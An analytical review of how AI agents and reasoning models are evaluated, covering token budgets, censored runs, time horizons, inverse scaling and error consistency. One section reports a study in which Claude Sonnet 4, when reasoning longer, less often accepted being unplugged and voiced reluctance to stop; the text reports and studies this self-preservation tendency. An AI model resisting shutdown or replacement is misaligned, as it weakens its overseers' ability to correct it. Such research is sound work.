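Researchers can read an agent's performance at a small token budget off a longer run. This is exact if the agent doesn't know its budget, because it can't act differently in its first million tokens depending on whether it will get one million or ten. An agent that knows it has only one million might skip a slow test or submit a rough answer early. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, notes that reading results off a long run is comparable to doing separate runs at each budget only if runs depend on the past and not on expectations about the future. METR would ideally tell agents their budget, but says it is unclear how large an effect knowing it has.

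The prompts that McFadyen and colleagues published don't mention a token budget, but they did not reproduce the full system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a run), which may have mentioned one. If it didn't, the curves correctly describe agents that are stopped without warning, but they probably understate how well agents would do if they knew their budget was small. A run stopped at one million tokens may contain a nearly finished answer that an agent that knew its limit would have submitted. The gain from a larger budget would then be somewhat smaller than the curves suggest, though an agent that knew it had 30 million tokens might also plan better and gain more.

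An experimenter could settle this by telling one batch of agents that they have a budget of one million tokens, then comparing their results with those from the first million tokens of runs with no announced budget. *OpenRUA* (2026), a study of agents that control robots, includes curves built in the same retrospective way, with a warning that they show when the recorded runs succeeded, not how agents would work under each budget.

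### Which submission counts

Counting a run as solved if any submission is correct is generous when the agent doesn't know which of its answers is correct. McFadyen and colleagues therefore rescored the runs without feedback using only the first or last submission. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then made it worse.

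They report no fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept a correct answer once they had one. This can hold only for the last submission, because they also report that resubmitting without feedback raises success there by 12.7 points over the first submission. A small pilot suggested that a language model choosing among the submissions could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

Resubmission added between 6.4 points (FrontierMath) and 17.3 points (Humanity's Last Exam), averaged over both feedback conditions. On Humanity's Last Exam, it added 25.2 points with oracle feedback and 9.3 without it, so much of the benefit of a large budget there depends on someone marking the answers. Feedback had no statistically significant effect on eventual success on FrontierMath, TerminalBench or HealthBench.

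### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues compared performance at their caps with performance at the budgets that published tests typically allow, using the highest budget where those tests use a range. The ± figures in the table appear to show the spread across the six models. The last column divides each gain by log10(cap / usual budget), since the comparisons cover very different budget ranges.

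| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

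TerminalBench gained its 1.3 points from only 1.4 times as many tokens, so its curve was climbing faster at that point than the average for Humanity's Last Exam, even though the paper groups it with SWE-Bench Pro as having little headroom beyond the usual budgets. For Humanity's Last Exam, the published limits count only the tokens a model writes, while the curves also count the tokens it reads, so the starting point is slightly too low and the gain slightly too high.

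Raising the token budget 625-fold, to ten million, added only 0.3 points on HealthBench, but the agents used far fewer tokens than they were assigned. Without feedback, every run ended because the model kept repeating its answer, and with feedback, only 0.5% of runs used up the budget. The experiment shows that these agents stop finding new answers early, but not that millions of tokens of sustained work on a medical question wouldn't help. The same caution applies to Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, where fewer than 8% of runs reached the cap with or without feedback. On TerminalBench, 34.5% did so without feedback and 13.2% with it.

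### The 25% figure for software tasks

AISI's blog post about this research, *More compute, more capability*, reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks (TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro) between one and ten million tokens. The paper's gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points are smaller because it measured from a higher starting budget. Published tests allow roughly 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 0.5 to 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. The blog post's starting point is near the low end of these ranges, while the paper started at the high end, after most of the improvement had occurred.

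The post doesn't specify whether the 25% software figure is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points, but it is probably relative. The post also gives a 22% increase for Humanity's Last Exam up to five million tokens, apparently also starting from one million. The six models gained only 11.9 points on average between 64,000 and five million tokens, or 15.5 with oracle feedback. Because the curve can't fall, the gain over the last part of that range can't exceed the gain over the whole range, so the 22% appears to be relative. If the software figure is relative too, it comes to about 13 points, because the agents ended up solving about two-thirds of the tasks.

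### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can have a higher curve because it solves tasks that older models couldn't, solves the same tasks more often, or needs fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured these as reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks that a model unlocks, meaning that at least two of its runs solve the task. Reliability is the share of runs that solve an unlocked task, and efficiency is the number of output tokens that a successful run needs. The researchers then estimated how each measure changed with release date, adjusting for task difficulty. Their coefficients imply the following differences between the oldest and newest model on each benchmark.

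| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Output tokens to solve an unlocked task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | no clear change |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | no clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 | +10 | −19% |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that progress came mainly from reach and reliability. That fits the results on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, but the 75% token saving on the hacking tasks is large. Even on the 27 hacking tasks that every model unlocked, the newest model needed about 60% fewer tokens than the oldest.

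Reach and reliability also overlap. With five runs per task, a model that solves a task 10% of the time has an 8% chance of unlocking it, compared with 81% for a model that solves it half the time. Some of the gain in reach may therefore come from models becoming more consistent at tasks they could already solve occasionally. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, according to AISI's post.

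### When a curve counts as flat

To decide whether a curve had levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues measured its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

g_cap = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log10(2)

Here y is the success rate in per cent, and g_cap is the gain in percentage points that a tenfold increase would bring at that slope. They call growth weak when g_cap is below 1.

Since log10(2) is 0.301, this threshold corresponds to a rise of 0.3 points over the second half of the budget. On a benchmark with 100 tasks and five runs per task in each condition, a rise of that size is 1.5 runs out of 500. The curve therefore counts as flat if one run first succeeds in the second half of the budget (g_cap = 0.66) and as still growing if two do (g_cap = 1.33).

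With so few late successes, chance strongly affects whether a curve counts as flat. If a curve's true slope is 2 points per tenfold increase, twice the threshold, about three late successes are expected. If they occur independently, there is still a 20% chance of seeing at most one and declaring a plateau. FrontierMath has only 60 runs per condition, so a single late success gives a measured slope of 5.5 points per tenfold increase. A FrontierMath curve with a true slope of 5 points would show no late successes about 40% of the time, and would then count as flat.

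The SWE-Bench Pro results look like what such a rule would produce by chance. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 were above the threshold both with and without feedback, Opus 4.5 only without it, and Opus 4.6 only with it. But all six models on TerminalBench and all ten on the short hacking tasks were above the threshold, which chance can't easily explain. The paper presents the rule as a descriptive convention, and publishing the number of late successes alongside it would be more informative.

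*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) uses a different rule for single questions: it takes the smallest budget at which that budget and all larger ones give at least 95% of the accuracy reached without a cap. It also estimates the uncertainty of that budget by resampling the data. A few late successes matter less under this rule, but it requires the accuracy without a cap, which is unknown for an agent whose accuracy is still rising at the largest budget the experimenters can afford.

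*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares different models by the tokens they happened to use on several benchmarks, and finds diminishing returns in every release period. The models that use the most tokens may differ from the others in many ways, so a flat stretch in a plot of scores against tokens needn't be a plateau for any one model.

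Performance can grow steadily with the logarithm of the token budget even as each extra token adds less. AISI's earlier post *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reports that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

### Censored runs

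If a run hits its cap without succeeding, its k_i is larger than the cap, but nobody knows by how much, or whether the agent would ever have succeeded. Statisticians call such a run censored, as they do the survival time of a patient who is still alive when a medical trial ends. Counting the run as a failure is correct for estimating how many tasks the agent solves within the cap, but underestimates how many it could solve with a larger one.

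A fixed token cap is relatively easy to correct for, because it stops every run at the same point, however well the run is going. Stopping runs that repeat themselves is harder to correct for, because those runs were probably less likely to succeed than others that had used as many tokens. A method that treats them as equally likely to succeed will be too optimistic.

Censoring affects long tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens that any successful agent used, for 211 software tasks from METR and 78 hacking tasks. Longer tasks needed more tokens, and the post describes the relationship as a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. Its example is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for an hour-long one. That is roughly a thousandfold increase, but the power law would give an increase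 of only 18 to 60 times. The exponent would fit the example better if it described how human time grows with tokens. AISI lists the analysis as forthcoming work, which may explain the discrepancy.

### How the budget changes a trend

An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. An 80% horizon of two hours means that the agent has an 80% chance of succeeding at tasks that take a person two hours. Researchers estimate the horizon by fitting a curve to how success rates fall as tasks get longer. A tight token budget shortens the horizon because the agent runs out of tokens on the longest tasks first.

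On AISI's short hacking tasks, raising the token budget twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million, raised the 80% horizon at the frontier about sevenfold, from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For one recent model, the horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. No agent finished The Last Ones, a task that takes an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

AISI found that newer models gained more from a larger token budget. For models released over the past year, the fitted trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the larger budget had multiplied every model's horizon by seven, the trend line on a logarithmic scale would have moved up without getting steeper. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives doubling times of 40 to 50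 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one.

The period chosen for the trend matters about as much. AISI had previously estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months (about 143 days) from models released since late 2024, using the same budget of 2.5 million tokens. Limiting the trend to the past year shortens this to 67 to 91 days.

The 60% is also best treated as a rough figure. If horizons double every 91 days, they double four times in a year, and a 60% steeper trend means 6.4 doublings. The extra 2.4 doublings are a factor of about 5, so if the newest models gain a factor of 7 from the larger budget, models from a year earlier would have gained a factor of only about 1.3. With a doubling time of 67 days, the older models' horizons would have shrunk, which can't happen when a success at a small budget also counts at every larger one. AISI reported in an earlier post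 that older models gained less, but still described their gains as substantial.

Agents that complete longer tasks with a larger token budget aren't necessarily getting more wasteful. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending more on the same task from doing larger tasks, which cost more just as a person costs more for 14 hours of work than for two.

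*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the same horizon curve can arise whether the risk of failure falls, stays constant or rises during a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. The curve alone therefore can't establish, for instance, that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets. A 50% success rate on one-hour tasks could mean that the agent has an even chance on each of them, or that it always solves half and never solves the rest. Repeated runs can distinguish these cases, because two runs of the same task would both succeed 25% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second. Zhao finds evidence of a rising risk for five frontier models in METR's older data, under assumptions that the data can't verify. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human completion times.

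### One long run or several short ones

AISI's post announced two technical papers. The first, on scaling across benchmarks, is the study by McFadyen and colleagues. The second, on analysing the scaling curves of individual tasks, appears to be *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026. Jorgensen and colleagues found that successful runs on any one task need similar numbers of tokens on a logarithmic scale. Each task's curve therefore rises fairly abruptly, and a benchmark's curve rises gradually only because it averages many of them, as in the example in the first section.

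The abruptness of these curves also explains why one long run differs from several short ones. If an agent had the same small chance of success, λ, with every token it spent, a run of B tokens would fail with probability e^(−λB). Ten runs of B/10 tokens would all fail with probability (e^(−λB/10))^10 = e^(−λB), so splitting the budget would make no difference. But if a task needs about three million tokens each time, one run of ten million will probably succeed, while ten runs of one million will all fail. Splitting helps when a run can commit early to a wrong approach and a fresh start has a better chance.

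McFadyen and colleagues tested this by comparing one run on the whole budget with ten runs on a tenth of it each, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. The table shows the average success rates at the caps, and its last column shows the total budget at which ten runs began to do better than one.

| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs | Ten runs better from |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |
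| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |

This comparison matches the token caps, but not the number of tokens used. On Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, nearly all unsuccessful runs stopped because the agent repeated itself, often with most of the budget unused, so ten runs can use up to ten times as many tokens as one. The large gains on these two benchmarks are partly due to fresh starts, which get the agent to keep working.

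Another weakness of the HealthBench gain is its noisy grader. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, gave scores that differed from those of two stronger models with a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such errors don't average out when only the best of ten runs counts, although the paper argues that they do because they go up as often as down. An answer worth 0.30 would pass the threshold of 0.38 by luck 37% of the time, and if the errors were independent, at least one of ten such answers would pass 99% of the time. Errors on the same question tend to be correlated, which reduces the inflation but surely doesn't eliminate it. The result for Humanity's Last Exam is much more reliable, because GPT-4o-mini accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers.

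Newer models gained less from splitting the budget across several runs. On FrontierMath, the three most recent models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run, although this is weak evidence because the test used only 12 problems. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that on open-ended tasks, where solutions can keep getting better, agents improved quickly at first but eventually fell behind independent attempts that used the same number of tokens, while human contestants kept improving. Long runs seem to help mainly when a task requires many steps and the agent can check its work along the way.

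Using the best of ten runs also requires being able to identify it. A programmer can run tests on ten patches, but a patient given ten different medical answers may have no similar way to choose between them.

### Cost per success

Irregular proposed choosing budgets by cost per success, the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. At a very small budget, almost every run fails, so the cost per success is high. As the budget grows, it falls and then rises again, because the extra tokens increasingly go to runs that will never succeed. AISI and Irregular both found this dip in their data on difficult hacking tasks.

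The five invented runs from earlier show the same pattern, assuming that each run stops as soon as it succeeds.

| Cap | Runs solved | Tokens spent on all five | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 4.4 million | 4.4 million |
| 2 million | 3 | 7.1 million | 2.4 million |
| 5 million | 3 | 13.1 million | 4.4 million |
| 10 million | 4 | 19.1 million | 4.8 million |

Of these caps, two million tokens uses the fewest tokens per success. Raising the cap from two million to ten million yields one more success for 12 million extra tokens. That may be too many for a company that wants many routine tasks done, but a safety tester who needs to know whether an agent can ever break into a system would accept it. In AISI's hacking tests, a run with a cap of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Most of the expense comes from running many tasks several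 times.

Using more tokens per turn doesn't always make a run more expensive. In *OpenRUA*, raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort increased its median output from 90 to 122 tokens per turn, but the average cost of a run fell from $11.8 to $10.0.

Evaluators would save more tokens if short runs could predict the results of long ones. Jorgensen and colleagues report that a statistical model fitted to 20 runs capped at one million tokens could distinguish successive generations of AI models, whereas the full test needs five runs on each of 107 tasks, capped at 50 million. But they also found that new models become able to do tasks that are hard to predict, so short runs may show that a model is better than the last one without showing which new tasks it can do.

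## Longer reasoning on a single question

The curves in the previous section could not fall because of the method used to produce them. But when a model reasons in writing and then gives a single final answer, it can reach the right result early and abandon it later, so performance can fall as the model reasons for longer. Researchers call a fall in performance at larger doses "inverse scaling".

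### Tasks on which more reasoning hurts

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks to look for such falls and tested nine models on them. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4; OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3; and the open-weight models Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

In the simplest tasks, the model has to count two items, such as an apple and an orange, in a prompt that also contains one to five distractors. The correct answer is always 2. The distractors are statements about probabilities (Misleading Math) or pieces of code (Misleading Python). In another task, the model predicts a student's grade from facts such as stress, sleep and hours of study. The last main task is a set of 200 zebra puzzles, in which the model uses a list of clues to work out who has which property.

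Gema and colleagues controlled the length of reasoning in the Claude and open-weight models by stating a token budget in the prompt, telling the models to use all of it, and adding a phrase such as "think harder". For OpenAI's models, they used the built-in low, medium and high settings. They ran every question three times at each budget. In a separate experiment, they set no budget, ran each question five times and ranked the five runs by length.

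As its assigned reasoning budget grew, Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85 and 90% on Misleading Math, and from a similar level to about 80% on Misleading Python. The other two Claude models also got worse on both tasks, while OpenAI's o3 stayed level on the first and improved on the second. In their written reasoning, models often considered the simple answer and then went back to the distractors. On the grades task, study hours were the best predictor of the real grades, but with larger budgets Opus 4's predictions followed study hours less closely and sleep and stress more closely. Nearly all models no longer had this problem when given 8 or 16 examples of students and their grades.

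Distractors can also help. In one variant, the counting question resembles the birthday paradox. The prompt gives the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. More distractors tended to raise accuracy here, most clearly for o3, probably because they made the paradox harder to recognise.

These results show that longer reasoning can lower accuracy, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. Gema and colleagues wrote new tasks because accuracy fell little or not at all on existing ones, and on standard arithmetic benchmarks the models stayed accurate at every reasoning length.

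Telling a model to "ultrathink" and use its whole budget might also make it look for complications, regardless of how many tokens it uses. Gema and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a prompt that let the model stop early. The Claude models still got worse on Misleading Math, so the demand to use every token can't be the whole explanation. On Misleading Python, Opus 4's decline was smaller with the milder prompt.

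### Stated self-preservation

Gema and colleagues also used 15 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviour relevant to AI safety. One set, Survival Instinct, has 953 questions, such as how the model feels about a plan to unplug it in favour of a better assistant. As Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning grew longer, the share of its answers that accepted such plans fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and stayed at 71 to 72% for R1, each over its own range of reasoning lengths.

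The paper focuses on this set because it showed a clear pattern, while most of the others gave flat or noisy curves. Picking the clearest of 15 sets exaggerates small effects, but it can't easily produce one this large. Even with only one independent answer per question, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.3 points, so the 13-point drop is more than five standard errors.

The meaning of the drop is less certain. Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any feelings about the matter. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it often described a reluctance to stop, while questioning whether that reluctance was real or simulated. The experiment measures which option the model selects in a questionnaire, and this is weak evidence about what it would do if someone tried to shut it down.

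### Sorting runs by length

Comparing long and short runs from ordinary use is much easier than assigning budgets, but it can mislead because hard questions cause both long reasoning and wrong answers. The agents' token use in the first section had the same problem. In the invented table below, a model answers an easy question and a hard question 100 times each.

| | Short runs correct | Long runs correct |
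|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Hard question | 6 of 20 (30%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Both together | 78 of 100 (78%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |

Length makes no difference on either question, yet long runs are 36 points less accurate overall, because most of them are attempts at the hard question. Statisticians call this confounding by difficulty, and a trend that vanishes or reverses within every group is known as Simpson's paradox. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) contains a real example that doesn't involve length. The correlation between a model's confidence in its answers and how much those answers depend on the written reasoning was −0.97 across language averages and −0.01 within a language.

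Harder questions don't always lead to longer runs. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that runs on easy questions were mostly short, while runs on questions the model never solved were spread over the whole range of lengths. Human difficulty ratings aren't a reliable correction either. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) found similar average lengths in the three hardest categories of GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

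A better correction is to compare runs of the same question. Gema and colleagues do this by ranking five runs. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) generates 16 runs per question and subtracts the question's average length and correctness from each run's values before correlating the two.

*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) expresses each run's length relative to the mean and standard deviation of the correct runs' lengths on that question. Length made little difference to accuracy on the easiest and hardest questions, but on partly solvable ones accuracy peaked near that mean or slightly below it. Some of that peak probably arises because the mean and standard deviation come only from correct runs. If only two runs of a question are correct, neither can lie more than one standard deviation from their mean, while the wrong runs can lie anywhere. The extremes will then contain mostly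 wrong runs even if length has no effect.

Comparing runs on the same question controls for the question's difficulty, but not for everything else that affects length. A model may make a mistake early in a run, reach a contradiction and generate thousands of tokens trying to resolve it. The mistake then causes both the length and the wrong answer, so cutting the run short wouldn't have corrected the answer.

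The experiments by Gema and colleagues show how much this can matter. The table is based on their summary and gives the number of models, out of nine, that clearly got worse.

| Task | With larger assigned budgets | In longer runs of the same question |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading Math | 3 | 7 |
| Misleading Python | 3 | 2 |
| Grades, without examples | 4 | 2 |
| Zebra puzzles | 0 | 9 |

On the zebra puzzles, four models improved with larger assigned budgets and five gave noisy results. The paper's main text, unlike its summary, describes a pronounced decline for R1. Yet for all nine models, longer runs of the same puzzle were less accurate. Gema and colleagues conclude that models are more prone to overthinking when they set the length themselves. Early mistakes that lengthen a run would also explain these results. The longest runs contained many attempts to resolve contradictions, which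 is consistent with both explanations.

The largest fall in accuracy in the paper has the same weakness. DeepSeek R1 dropped from 70% to 30% on Misleading Math with five distractors when the runs were ranked by length, but showed no clear decline with assigned budgets. Runs that happen to include more reasoning about the distractors will be both longer and more often wrong, so the ranked result doesn't show that longer reasoning caused the errors.

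*Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with rejection sampling, in which the experimenter generates runs until one has the desired length. Accuracy fell as length increased. This method sorts runs by the length they happened to reach rather than assigning them a length, even though the experimenter chooses which length to keep.

### When a model ignores its budget

Comparing results by assigned dose avoids these problems. The experimenter fixes the groups in advance, so early mistakes can't move a run from one group to another. Medical statisticians do the same in intention-to-treat analysis, which counts patients in the group they were assigned to, even if some never took the drug.

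This comparison measures the effect of assigning a budget. If the budget doesn't change how long the model reasons, the curve will be flat even if reasoning length has a large effect. In the experiments by Gema and colleagues, larger budgets produced longer reasoning, but the correlation was modest and the relationship was not linear. They plotted the average actual reasoning length for each assigned budget, which keeps the groups intact and shows how much the doses differed.

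*s1* (2025), a paper on controlling reasoning length, proposes a measure called Control. This is the share of evaluations in which the number of reasoning tokens stays between a set minimum and maximum, though the paper usually sets only a maximum. A model that always stopped after fifty tokens would then get a perfect score, so a dose-response study also needs to check that larger budgets lengthen the reasoning.

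When a model follows its budget only partly, the experimenter can still estimate the effect of length. Suppose that raising the budget from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens lengthens the average reasoning from 900 to 2,300 tokens and lowers accuracy from 80% to 76% (invented figures). Per 1,000 tokens of budget, the loss is about 0.6 points. Per 1,000 tokens of actual reasoning it is

(80 − 76) / (2.3 − 0.9) = 2.9 points.

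Economists call this an instrumental-variable estimate. It assumes that the instruction affects the answer only through the length of the reasoning, which is doubtful for a prompt that says "ultrathink". It is also very imprecise when the actual lengths hardly differ. With an open-weight model, the experimenter can instead enforce the length by blocking the marker that ends the reasoning or inserting it early. This controls the dose more tightly, but the model may behave differently when interrupted.

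### Results on newer models

Gema and colleagues tested models from 2025. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) varied the reasoning settings of two newer models on questions about office documents. GPT-5.5 scored between 59.11% and 59.81% at four reasoning levels, although the highest used about twice as much compute as the lowest. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 2.1 points higher with a setting that adapts the amount of reasoning than with the standard one. These results show no harm from longer reasoning, but a twofold range is narrow for a dose-response curve, and the questions weren't designed to distract the models. The benchmark also didn't test whether newer Claude models still get worse at counting fruit when they reason for longer.

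Other work from 2026 suggests that the point where more reasoning stops helping depends on the question. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracks how answers change as reasoning grows and puts the start of overthinking at about 2,000 tokens for easy problems and 8,000 for hard ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy reportedly peaks at 16,000 reasoning tokens per model call, so McFadyen and colleagues used that limit in the agent experiments where larger total budgets helped. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that wastes tokens after the model has found the answer from reasoning that turns a right answer into a wrong one. Accuracy levels off in the first case and falls in the second.

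### Splitting error into bias and variance

Longer reasoning might also change how consistent a model's errors are, which accuracy doesn't show. To measure this, let X be the model's numerical answer in one run, y the correct answer, and μ the average of X over many runs of the same question. Then

(X − y)² = (X − μ)² + 2(X − μ)(μ − y) + (μ − y)².

Over many runs, X − μ averages zero, so the middle term disappears:

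E[(X − y)²] = (μ − y)² + E[(X − μ)²].

The left side is the expected squared error. The first term on the right is the squared bias, the part of the error that averaging over runs can't remove. The second is the variance, which measures how much the runs scatter. The share of error due to variance is the second term divided by the total.

In an invented example, two models estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. Model A answers 110 every time. Model B answers 90 in half of its runs and 110 in the other half.

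| | Average answer | Squared bias | Variance | Expected squared error | Share due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| Model B | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |

If a larger reasoning budget turned a model like A into one like B, the curve of its average error would stay flat, and a curve of its average answer would wrongly suggest that B makes no errors. The difference between A and B matters in practice because averaging k runs divides the variance by k but does not change the bias. With four runs, B's expected squared error falls from 100 to 25, while A's stays at 100. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the 1/k rule with 320 answers per question from o4-mini.

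For answers that are simply right or wrong, the share has a plain meaning. Score a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, with a target of 1. On a question the model gets right with probability p, the expected squared error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). The share due to variance is therefore just p. For a whole benchmark, adding up the variances and dividing by the sum of the errors gives

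share due to variance = p̄(1 − ρ),

where p̄ is the average success rate and ρ is the within-task correlation from the section on repeated runs. A model that always solves the same 60% of tasks has a share of 0, and one that solves every task 60% of the time has a share of 60%. Because p̄ appears in the formula, the share tends to rise as a model gets more accurate, so comparisons between models or doses with different success rates need care.

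Separating bias from variance takes many runs per question. The average answer over K runs is uncertain, which adds variance/K to the estimated squared bias. With five runs, a fifth of the variance is counted as squared bias, compared with a thirtieth with 30 runs.

### Whether errors become less consistent

Hägele and colleagues ran each question at least 30 times to test whether longer reasoning makes errors less consistent. Their main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included GPQA, the general knowledge test MMLU, SWE-bench Verified's coding tasks and the safety questions used by Gema and colleagues. For multiple-choice questions, they applied a version of the split suited to probabilities. On GPQA and MMLU, they let the commercial models divide their probability among the options, so that a model could express doubt without switching answers.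 For code, they applied the squared-error version to each unit test.

The researchers compared reasoning lengths in three ways. First, they sorted questions by average reasoning length, or by number of actions for the coding tasks, and found that the share of error due to variance rose with length. They acknowledge that question difficulty confounds this comparison. Second, they split the runs of each question at the median length. On GPQA and SWE-bench, the longer half had a clearly higher variance share, although its accuracy was about the same. Third, they assigned larger reasoning budgets on GPQA. Accuracy rose, and the variance share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

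The paper's abstract states that failures become more incoherent "the longer models spend reasoning and taking actions". This fairly describes the first two comparisons, but it could also be read as a claim that extra reasoning makes errors less consistent. Only the third comparison tests that claim, and in most of its results extra reasoning made errors more consistent. However, Hägele and colleagues cite an experiment by Ghosal and colleagues (2025) in which injecting tokens to prolong the reasoning increased the variance. The two results needn't conflict, because injected tokens may disrupt a model in ways that a larger reasoning budget doesn't.

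The LessWrong post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the median split. A short argument may plausibly support only one or two of the answer options, while a long one can be made to support any of them. The difference would then come from the questions rather than the models. This explanation is plausible, and the split can't rule it out. If it is right, long runs would still be less predictable than short ones, but it would weaken the case that models lose track as they reason.

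Other critics object to the measure itself. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong user RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, so it counts as highly incoherent, even though it is hardly ever wrong. RobertM asks why this should reassure anyone that the model won't pursue harmful goals. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that having such a model would put us in a much better position, and that he trusts measured trends more than thought experiments. Another reply on the authors' behalf conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and proposed the more precise "cross-sample error-consistency". This term fits the experiments better, since a model can give a different answer in every run while reasoning consistently within each one.

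## Larger tool menus and missing tools

The harness gives the model a text description, called a schema, of each available tool's name, purpose and arguments. With a longer menu, the agent has more text to read and more tools to rule out before it acts. In *ToolBottleneckBench*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how much longer menus reduce the agent's success, then traced most of the reduction to a limit in their own harness.

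### From 8 tools to 128

The benchmark has 36 task families built from synthetic office records, such as accounts, emails and calendars. In one family, the model must decide whether to escalate an overdue case. A program produces matched variants within each family by changing one load at a time, while the request, facts, correct answer and required tools stay the same. Xu and colleagues ran the variants on 21 configurations from seven organisations, where a configuration is a model with a particular provider and harness settings.

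The menu contained 8, 32 or 128 tool schemas, always including the ones the model needed. The extra tools closely resemble the right ones but belong to another workspace, region or collection, and none of them returned a record in 13,158 test calls. This makes the number of tools a clean dose, because a larger menu adds only text and wrong options. The text grows about sixteenfold, from 3,481 to 55,176 bytes.

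Going from 8 to 128 tools lowered the success rate by 12.3 points when the harness removed the useless tools after the agent had called a correct one, and by 17.5 points when the full menu stayed visible throughout. Removing the useless tools this way requires an answer key. Both figures compare only the smallest and largest menus.

### Responses cut off at 1,024 tokens

The harness capped each response at 1,024 tokens and ended any run that hit the cap. That is plenty for a tool call, since 99% of responses in successful runs had at most 476 tokens, but on many routes the reasoning before the call also counts toward the cap. The share of runs that ended at the cap rose from 1.6% with 8 tools to 13.6% with 128 tools. Of the 411 runs that hit the cap with 128 tools, 391 had not made any tool calls.

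The automatic grader obscured this by labelling 849 failures in the benchmark as tool-selection errors. None of those runs had called a tool, and 838 of them had hit the cap.

Across the 21 configurations, the menu effect closely followed the share of runs that hit the cap (a correlation of −0.95). The eight configurations that never hit it changed by between −2.1 and +2.8 points. However, every run that hits the cap counts as a failure, so part of this correlation is automatic. A model might also reason for longer because the menu confuses it, and then fail however high the cap is. In the 2,595 pairs where neither run hit the cap, the drop was only 1.5 points, but those pairs may have been easier.

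Xu and colleagues therefore raised the cap sixteenfold. They took the six configurations that had hit the original cap in at least 20% of their runs with 128 tools, added two controls, and ran all eight twice at each cap during the same period.

| Configuration | Runs with 128 tools that hit the low cap | Menu effect, cap of 1,024 (points) | Menu effect, cap of 16,384 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
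| GLM-5.3 | 69.8% | −61.8 | −2.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.9% | −62.8 | −2.1 |
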